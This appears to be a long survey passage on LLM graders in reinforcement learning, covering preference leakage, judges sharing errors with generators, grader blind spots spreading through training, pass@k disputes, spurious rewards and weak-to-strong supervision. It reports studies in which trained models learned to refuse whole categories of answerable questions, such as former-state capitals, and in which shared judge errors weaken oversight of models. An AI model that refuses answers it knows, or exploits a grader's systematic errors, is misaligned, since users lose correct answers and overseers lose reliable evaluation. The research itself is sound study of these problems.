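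On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher than the two judges' average of 45.95%. The same calculation for Gemini and its own student gives 16.9%. The mean of these two percentages, 18.4%, is the preference leakage score. Each judge favored its own student more than the other judge did, but we can't tell which judge is wrong because these questions have no answer key.

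The score was lower when the relationship was more distant. The table shows averages over the two benchmarks for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as writers and judges.

| Relationship between writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

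Descent does not always inflate the score. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student, possibly because the two judges prefer similar writing.

Much of the inflation seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the score for Llama and Gemini fell from 18.8% to 14.6%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on recognising them.

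Li and colleagues used the judges to score finished models and did not use their preferences as rewards. The closest they came to reward training was using DPO to train the students on the writer's verdicts on pairs of answers instead of on its text, which reduced the score to 5.2%. The largest figures therefore apply to models that imitate a judge's writing and may overstate the problem for a generator that writes its own answers and only receives scores.

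### Measuring shared errors

Two models can agree often without having anything in common. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. If the two models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is

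c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

With c_obs for the observed agreement, the error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The measure is 0 when the models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The table gives three invented cases in which a generator and a judge each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. In the middle case, both get every easy question and 60% of the hard ones right, and their errors among the hard questions are unrelated.

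| | Unrelated errors | Unrelated errors, half the questions hard | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 | 74 |
| Only the generator right | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Only the judge right | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Judge's error rate where the generator is wrong | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The last row matters most for grading because it gives the highest possible false-positive rate for a judge that solves each problem itself before comparing answers. This judge's overall error rate is 20% in every column, but its error rate on the problems the generator gets wrong can be as high as 70%. The middle column shows that models can share some errors simply because some questions are hard for all models.

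Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a judge that arrives at £46 for the coat would reject £50. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure for multiple-choice questions, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as k, but the observed agreement is now the probability that both models choose the same option:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

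Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. CAPA's chance level is calculated as if each model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option that even unrelated models would choose, so CAPA can be above zero without any common training.

### Judges and models that err alike

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones.

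Every judge accepted more answers from models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, because an accurate model is more likely to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 and were weaker for judges with 32 billion parameters or more. Even so, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% to 41%). Accuracy was measured on the multiple-choice version of the questions, so the control is imperfect if some models do relatively better without options.

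Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared checking within and between families of models. (This is not the Lu who led *ContextRL*.) They tested 37 models on nine tasks, from sudoku to graduate-level science, and calculated

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy

This is close to the generation-verification gap for a grader that accepts or rejects answers. Because it pools answers across questions, a judge can show a positive gain just by accepting more answers to easy questions than to hard ones, which would not improve the answer to any single question. It still predicted well which pairs would improve most when the generator kept sampling until the judge accepted an answer.

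Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. We would expect this pattern if models in the same family share errors.

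Other explanations are possible. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each setting also averages over different generators. For a strong judge, the other families include many weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot and which have more room to improve. Finally, the study counts a base model and its post-trained version as different families, even though the post-trained version starts from the base model's weights, so "cross-family" models can share training data.

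### Is shared training data the cause?

*Preference Leakage* varied which model wrote the students' training text and kept the prompts the same, so it tested the causal effect of training on a particular model's text. The effect it found was largely on style. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran a comparable test for factual errors. Models in one family may share errors because they share training data, but they also share architecture and training methods, and models of similar skill tend to fail on the same hard questions.

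Goel and colleagues also report that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and they warn of shared blind spots. Shared training data could be the cause, but mistakes in a benchmark would produce the same trend. Suppose that 3% of questions have a wrong answer key and that good models tend to give the true answer to them. Those models would then be marked wrong for the same answers. For two models with measured accuracies of 60%, these questions account for at most 3 of every 40 recorded errors. At 90%, they account for up to 3 of every 10. A convincing test would need models with different training data but the same skill and methods.

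### What passes from a grader to new questions

A shared error limits training only if the generator learns it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether generators do, using 814 training runs. Their generators, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered short factual questions from memory. The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raised the expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run used 750 questions from one collection (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) for training and about 750 new questions for testing.

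The graders included an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. In other runs, Yue and Vance chose which errors the grader would make, so they could compare an error's effect on new questions with its effect on the training questions. In the table, 0 means the error stayed on the training questions and 1 means it carried over fully to new questions.

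| Grader's error | Carry-over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges mostly reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects the right answers that one strict judge rejects | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers when they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

An arbitrary wrong answer is useful to the generator only when the same question comes up again. But the generator can detect length and question type in new cases, so errors that correlate with them carry over.

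The trained models also inherited little of what their graders got right. Yue and Vance compared them with the untrained model using a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers to each question and say "I don't know" where the fewest agreed. With true reward on a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and models trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it. Training with graders that had the correct answers or used a much stronger model changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Training with a grader that had no knowledge of its own caused similar changes in both directions. After subtracting these, the graders' knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

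This result probably depends on the task. Learning who directed one film doesn't help a model name the director of another, but a method for solving one percentage problem works on others. A strong KL penalty also kept the generators close to their starting point. The study is therefore good evidence that rewards don't pass isolated facts from grader to generator, but it doesn't rule out that a grader's knowledge of mathematics would carry over.

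### Twelve verdicts on capital cities

At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the generators seldom learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the score an answer needed to be accepted. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained generator's answers. Llama was right on 83% of its PopQA answers, so any grader this strict must reject more than half of the right ones, however accurate its scores are.

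The judges made these rejections more often on some topics than others. Before training, Llama could correctly answer twelve of its training questions about the capitals of former states, but a Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being right, just below the 0.98 threshold. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of 187 other questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It gave that reply to only 1% of questions about present-day capitals.

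When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so it had retained most of those answers. Strictness alone explains part of the loss, since models trained with randomly placed rejections abstained about as often overall and refused 54% of the former-state capitals.

To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve capitals. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals outside its training set when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them. These figures are averages of three runs. The highest refusal rate in any run with the acceptances was 13%, and the lowest with the rejections was 79%. This is strong evidence that a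 few consistent grading errors can make the trained model lose a whole category.

The problem barely showed in the usual summary numbers. The two sets of models abstained on 8% and 6% of new PopQA questions, and their rewards under the answer key were 74.1 and 71.4. Detecting the problem would have required counting refusals by type of question.

With a live judge at this lenient setting, the loss was less consistent. Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals under the Qwen judge and 38% under a Mistral judge, with large differences between runs. It refused only 3% under a Gemma judge and 7% under an OLMo judge.

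At the strictest setting, Llama also refused 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. By contrast, the OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals, but the model it trained refused only 5% of them. The judge's scores for the two kinds of capital differed only in degree, but the generator almost followed a rule of refusing former-state capitals and answering present-day ones. Ding's theory, in which different problems affect shared weights, is one possible explanation, since a few rejections of similar answers push those weights in the same direction.

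The effect spread beyond questions about former states. On new questions that asked which country a place is in, Llama refused to answer 83% of those it had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% when it was trained on equally strict but random rejections. Yue and Vance could not test whether the effect would also spread in open-ended requests, because the judges' rejections there did not concentrate on particular categories.

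### Why five judges were no better than one

Judges from different families accepted many of the same wrong answers in Zhou's self-play experiment, and here they also rejected many of the same right ones. On PopQA, when one of four judges at the strictest setting rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. If rejections by judges this strict had been unrelated, at least two of the others would have agreed in about 45 to 64% of cases.

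A majority vote of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected eleven of the twelve training capitals for Qwen and ten for Llama. The models trained with this jury refused to give 85% and 95%, respectively, of the other former-state capitals they had known before training. A looser jury, which accepted about as many wrong answers as the single judges did at an intermediate setting, rejected only two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. This jury might have done better, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with it.

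Lack of knowledge explains only some of the judges' wrong rejections. On TriviaQA, 67 to 81% of the Qwen judge's wrong rejections were on questions that it could answer correctly itself. Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the loss of the former-state capitals, because the effect persisted for the Qwen generator on states with only one accepted capital. A common gap in web text is a plausible explanation, since the judges came from different developers, but the experiments did not test this by varying the judges' training data.

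### A grader with no knowledge of its own

If a judge adds little knowledge and can pass on its blind spots, a generator might do as well without one. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained generator. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the shared answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Unlike in TTRL, the vote was fixed before training, so the generator could not change its own reward by drifting towards unanimity.

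Across six combinations of generator and question set, models trained this way scored 0.2 points lower on average than those trained with the answer key. They refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% when trained with the strictest Qwen judge.

The average somewhat overstates how well the vote performs. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37 to 39% of the answers that an audit counted as right, and training with it often made models refuse too much. On the other two question sets, the vote scored about 1.2 points below the key. Most of that difference came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was often confident and wrong. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 closed the gap, but finding the right cut-off requires some labelled questions.

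A better grader still helped a little. Models trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes, although Sonnet also audited the answers, which may have favoured the models it had judged in training. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they checked. The vote worked about as well as an answer key because the models mainly had to learn when to abstain, and a model's agreement with itself provides much of the information needed for that.

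### The same wrong answer on many questions

In the former-state runs, errors spread by making the generator refuse. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied when wrong answers spread. They used a network with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly, and had it answer 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate was the same throughout. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

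In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, this should make no difference. Two accepted answers keep their original ratio, as £48 and £50 did in the first section. But ordinary training takes small steps on weights that all the problems share. Suppose that the average reward is V. An accepted answer then has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of the occasions when the model gives it, the average push on that answer is

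u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V at 0.6, an error that the checker accepts 80% of the time gets a push of +0.2, while one that it accepts 30% of the time gets −0.3. As training raises V, an error can become more common at first and less common later. The formula doesn't include the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues derive a fuller version that weights each problem by how strongly it affects the others, but they caution that this version covers only one of several influences on the outcome.

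At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability that earned a reward. With Adam, a common optimiser, this share fell to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer applied to a single problem, but ended at 16% when all 64 problems shared one. The 16% is an average of ten runs that varied widely, and in the median run the share fell slightly, to 11%. The difference between the two cases was much larger with plain gradient descent, where the shared error completely replaced the correct answers and accuracy dropped to zero. When each problem had its own copy of the network, so that training on one could not affect another, the number of problems sharing an error made no difference.

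With Adam at the two highest learning rates, however, isolated errors grew in all ten runs instead of fading. At every learning rate where training converged, shared errors ended up more common than isolated ones.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a shared error and isolated ones. Each repair removed the same number of false positives, so a developer who counted only the checker's errors would have rated them equally good. But removing the shared error left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the isolated ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. About 6 points of the difference also appeared in a model without shared weights.

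The experimenters planted identical wrong answers in the network's earlier training. Misconceptions in language models produce less uniform errors. A model that treats equal percentage rises and falls as cancelling out will answer that a £50 coat still costs £50 after both changes, and that an £80 coat still costs £80. A judge with the same misconception will accept both answers, and the results with kinds of question suggest that training could spread such a mistake. But neither study tested a wrong method that gives different answers to different questions.

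## Would a perfect grader remove the ceiling?

A perfect grader would remove the grader ceiling but not the generator ceiling, because a reward can only favour answers that the generator produces. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some experiments with answer keys suggest that training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but in others, models solved some problems only after training.

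### When every answer is wrong

A generator that finds the right price of the coat once in 1,000 attempts will get all eight answers in a group wrong 99.2 per cent of the time (0.999⁸). Every advantage in such a group is zero because the rewards are all equal, so the model learns no more from it with a perfect answer key than with a broken grader that rejects everything.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group avoids this. If the generator succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

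1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A rare success has a large effect. A single right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. In a training set of 7,500 problems this hard, about 60 groups would contain a success on each pass through the data, so the run as a whole gets some signal. But any particular problem probably gets none, because the chance of even one right answer in 20 passes, or 160 attempts, is only 15 per cent.

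The zero arises because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also used recipes without this comparison. In these, a wrong answer earns −1, so when every sampled answer is wrong, training makes them all less likely. Suppose the model answers £50 in 90 per cent of samples and the correct £48 in 0.1 per cent. If training halves the share of £50 and the other answers keep their proportions, £48 rises to 0.55 per cent. Most of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers, because the model has learned only what to avoid.

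### More reliable on some problems, worse on others

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a separate work from Yue and Vance's), which compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other researchers had trained against answer keys. The trained models did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 per cent with 128 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues report the same pattern for programming, where a model is unlikely to pass all the unit tests by luck.

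They conclude that this kind of training is mostly sharpening guided by known correct answers: the model more often finds solutions it could already produce. They also report that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, and that learning from a stronger model's solutions could enable a model to solve new problems, while rewards did not.

An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

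| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Average accuracy has almost doubled, but the model now usually fails problem B even with 256 attempts, although the grader made no mistakes. Song and colleagues found no fall in pass@k when they graded against correct answers, but they trained on filtered answers instead of using reinforcement learning, so the loss may depend on the training method.

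### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be as high as 1.16 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about one in eleven groups of eight attempts would contain a right answer, so the model could learn from a problem classed as unsolved through ordinary training.

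One right answer among hundreds of attempts doesn't prove much either. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23 per cent of the problems at k = 256 and 64 per cent at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model reasoned validly to the answer at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they suggest that luck does not explain most of the base models' success.

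Sampling settings also affect which solutions can appear. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set top-p to 0.95, so the model picks each token from only the most likely candidates, which together hold about 95 per cent of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that group can't appear, however large k is.

A correct answer among 256 samples is useful in practice only if something can pick it out. On a question with no answer key, that requires another grader, so high pass@k alone is not a usable skill.

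### Problems gained and lost during one run

Chen and colleagues argue that pass@k falls because of how training distributes its updates across problems. Doubling a success rate of 0.1 per cent raises pass@256 from 23 to 40 per cent, whereas raising a success rate from 12.5 to 90 per cent leaves pass@256 at practically 100 per cent. So once the model gets one answer in eight right, more training on that problem hardly affects pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems.

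In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The average doesn't show the gains on some problems. Across three held-out benchmarks, the untrained model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems. After two passes, the model solved 70 of these at least once, but after 20 passes it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it could originally solve.

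Luck could explain many of the gains. If an unchanged model makes two batches of 256 attempts at a problem and gets it right only once in total, that success will be in the second batch half the time. If it gets the problem right five times, all five will be in the second batch about 3 per cent of the time. Only three of the 70 early gains had five or more right answers. Even those three are weak evidence, because a hundred problems with five right answers each would produce about three such cases by chance. A second batch of attempts by the untrained model would show how many gains to expect from luck alone.

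The losses are much harder to attribute to chance. Chance should produce gains and losses equally often, but by the end there were four times as many losses as gains, and before training the model had answered 32 of the lost problems correctly at least five times.

Chen and colleagues also tried training only on groups with no right answer, using a method that learns from wrong answers. This raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on the harder benchmarks, whereas training on groups with more successes tended to lower it. But the all-wrong groups included problems the model could sometimes solve. On a problem with a pass@256 of 99 per cent, the model still gives eight wrong answers in a row 87 per cent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned from problems it could never solve.

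The proposed method skips any problem if at least half of the eight answers are right, and gives the most weight to the hardest remaining problems. The table compares pass@256 for this method and for standard training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Standard training | Skipping easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
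| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method prevented the losses while raising pass@1 by 9 to 13 points on the first three benchmarks. It did much less to extend the range of problems the model could solve. The one sizeable gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30, and each method was run only once. Chen and colleagues therefore provide fairly good evidence that the recipe causes the shrinkage Yue and colleagues saw, but weaker evidence that the model learns to solve new problems from an answer key.

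### Better steps make long solutions reachable

A model can fail at a long problem because it is unreliable at each step. If it gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. At 70 per cent per step, the probability rises to 17 per cent, and the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 2 per cent to 77 per cent.

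Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (a separate work from *When Updating Stops Being Learning*), using tasks that models could not have memorised. They built four symbolic systems based on coded distances, cipher rotors, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. In the rotor system, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and two settings are combined by adding them letter by letter, wrapping back to 0 after 25, so ACZ and BBC make BDB. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 one-step tasks with an exact answer check, then tested them on 800 tasks with two to five steps.

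On some of these longer tasks, the untrained models failed all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those tasks at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent on the tasks they solved that often. Luck can't plausibly explain the change, since zero successes in 128 attempts implies a true rate below roughly 2.3 per cent. This is stronger evidence that training extends what a model can solve than Chen and colleagues' count of gains. It also shows that a model can learn to solve a problem that never earned it a reward, provided that easier problems train the same steps.

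Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because they define ability by whether the model can solve the task within a realistic number of attempts. On Yue and colleagues' view, one could reply that training only strengthened steps the model already knew. The two descriptions are compatible, and both fit the arithmetic example, in which training cut the average number of attempts needed for a solution from about 400 to six.

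Part of the result may instead come from the models learning the notation or the required answer format, which would also have made longer tasks solvable. The average reward was near zero at the start of training, even though the tasks had only one step, so the models may have had trouble with the notation or format at first. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had previously done well.

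### A few worked solutions from a teacher

If no easier problems teach the missing step, a teacher model can supply it, as in an experiment by Cai and colleagues. They gave each student model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked out problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the student trained on the solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. They repeated the cycle three times with five student models, and none saw more than 103 worked solutions in total.

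Training with the teacher raised average pass@256 on two AIME competitions and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the untrained models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the untrained models had failed. They also failed 38 problems that the untrained models had solved.

Caution is needed because the percentages and problem counts are sometimes inconsistent, and some starting scores are surprisingly low. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason got only 15 per cent of MATH-500 right on the first attempt, whereas Chen and colleagues' untrained Qwen model got 64.5 per cent. The low scores could be due to unfinished or badly formatted answers, and if so, part of the improvement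 came from fixing them.

The training also combined two changes, adding the teacher's solutions and selecting problems by difficulty. A run with the same selection but no teacher would separate their effects. Because the teacher's solutions bring in outside information, we can't tell from the result what an answer key alone would do. However, ordinary training without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks, including from 12 to 37 per cent on AIME 2025, so the decline that Yue and colleagues observed is not universal.

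### Gains from random rewards

If a model becomes more accurate when trained with an answer key, that doesn't prove it learned from the key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, summarises the best-known example, Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

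Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, but a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason in a code-like style that worked well on these problems.

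Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test. They gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

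The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, so it had very likely seen many of them in training.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. On these, the model improved steadily with correct rewards, didn't reliably improve with random rewards, and quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers. They conclude that memorisation rather than mathematical strength explains the success of random rewards. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but these results don't rule out a role for mathematical strength. Long calculations with fractions and powers differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

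They also found that the Qwen base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to the accuracy it had without that format. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that benchmark gains may come from peculiarities of the training set-up.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accepts that Qwen2.5 had memorised test material, and asks why the model needed training to use it. It proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen may still have seen the test questions.

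*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment in which an OLMo-2 model received random rewards, and even the questions were strings of random tokens. One version included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the other didn't. Their final accuracy differed sharply, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction alone can apparently prompt useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Recall of particular training questions can't explain the difference, though recall may still contribute on a test that the model has memorised.

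These findings weaken some of the earlier evidence on both sides. Zuo and colleagues got their large gains from majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so recall may have contributed. Recall could also have raised the base models' pass@k in Yue and colleagues' comparison, since each of a model's 256 attempts is another chance to remember an answer. But Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing with Llama and on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no memorised problems. To credit a gain to the answer key, a study needs to include a comparison run with random rewards and use test questions newer than the model.

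### Problems with no known answer

Open problems, such as those in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set (September 2026), go further because they have no known published answer that a model could memorise. A model that solves one has not copied the answer, unless a solution had gone unnoticed in an older paper. It may still have combined published methods, as mathematicians do.

Such a solution is evidence that models can go beyond the answers in their training data, but it doesn't show what made this possible. Developers of leading models have not disclosed enough about their training to separate the effects of answer keys, proof checkers, model judges and human-written solutions. To credit the solution to reinforcement learning, we would need to know whether the same model could have found it before that stage, with the same tools and as many attempts.

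### Which limits are fixed?

Developers can change most of the limits in these experiments. Learning from wrong answers provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, and stopping training earlier or skipping easy problems preserves rare solutions. Practice on easier problems that share steps with the hard ones, or a few solutions from a teacher, can also shift the starting model's limits.

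A better grader doesn't reduce the number of attempts a model needs to get its first success. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the model needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That is roughly 700 attempts if the success rate is one in 1,000, and 700,000 if it is one in a million. Only raising p lowers that number, so a problem with a tiny success rate is out of reach in practice, even if the model could solve it in principle.

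A different limit applies to facts that the model can't work out, because even with a perfect grader it can learn only the answers that are checked. Each verdict from an answer key carries at most one bit. If the coat in the shop in Leeds costs a whole number of pounds up to £200, a model could learn its price by trying every number, but that wouldn't tell it the price of the next coat. Yue and Vance's results fit this, since training with an answer key did little for factual questions outside the training set.

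## Can a model outgrow its grader, or the grader improve with it?

Most tasks have no perfect grader, so developers must either keep an imperfect one or try to improve it during training. A generator can become more accurate than a fixed grader if the grader's mistakes are random, but it tends to copy mistakes that follow a pattern. Training the grader too has raised performance in several experiments. But nearly all of them used some information from outside the models, even one that tested a method its developers describe as using no data.

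### Learning from a teacher that is often wrong

Suppose a weak teacher model answers yes-or-no questions about prices, such as whether a rise and an equal fall cancel out, and a stronger student model learns from its answers. There are 100 types of question, and all questions of one type have the same true answer. The student sees 15 answered questions of each type, then gives the teacher's more common answer to every question of that type. The table compares three teachers, each right 70 per cent of the time.

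| Teacher's errors | Student's accuracy, 15 examples per type | Student's accuracy, very many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at random on 30% of every type | 95% | 100% |
| Always wrong on 30 types, always right on 70 | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong 60% of the time on 40 types and 10% on the other 60 | 69% | 60% |

Random errors cancel because the student has only one rule per type and can't represent individual errors. The second teacher's errors follow a rule, which the student copies exactly. The third student ends up worse than its teacher because, where the teacher is wrong 60 per cent of the time on a type, the student learns a rule that is wrong every time. Yue and Vance's generator similarly generalised too far when it learned from a few rejected capitals to refuse a whole kind of question.

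Real students aren't limited to one rule per type. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels if it trains on them for long enough, though this mostly harms its answers to those questions. The table also leaves out what a capable student already knows. If pretraining has taught it how percentages work, it may learn the true rule more easily than a weak teacher's confused one.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

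Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of this idea at OpenAI. They fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is its accuracy after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the student scores 75 with the teacher's labels and 90 with true ones, the student has recovered 50 per cent of the gap. C corresponds to the generator ceiling, so any shortfall from 100 per cent is the price of the teacher's errors.

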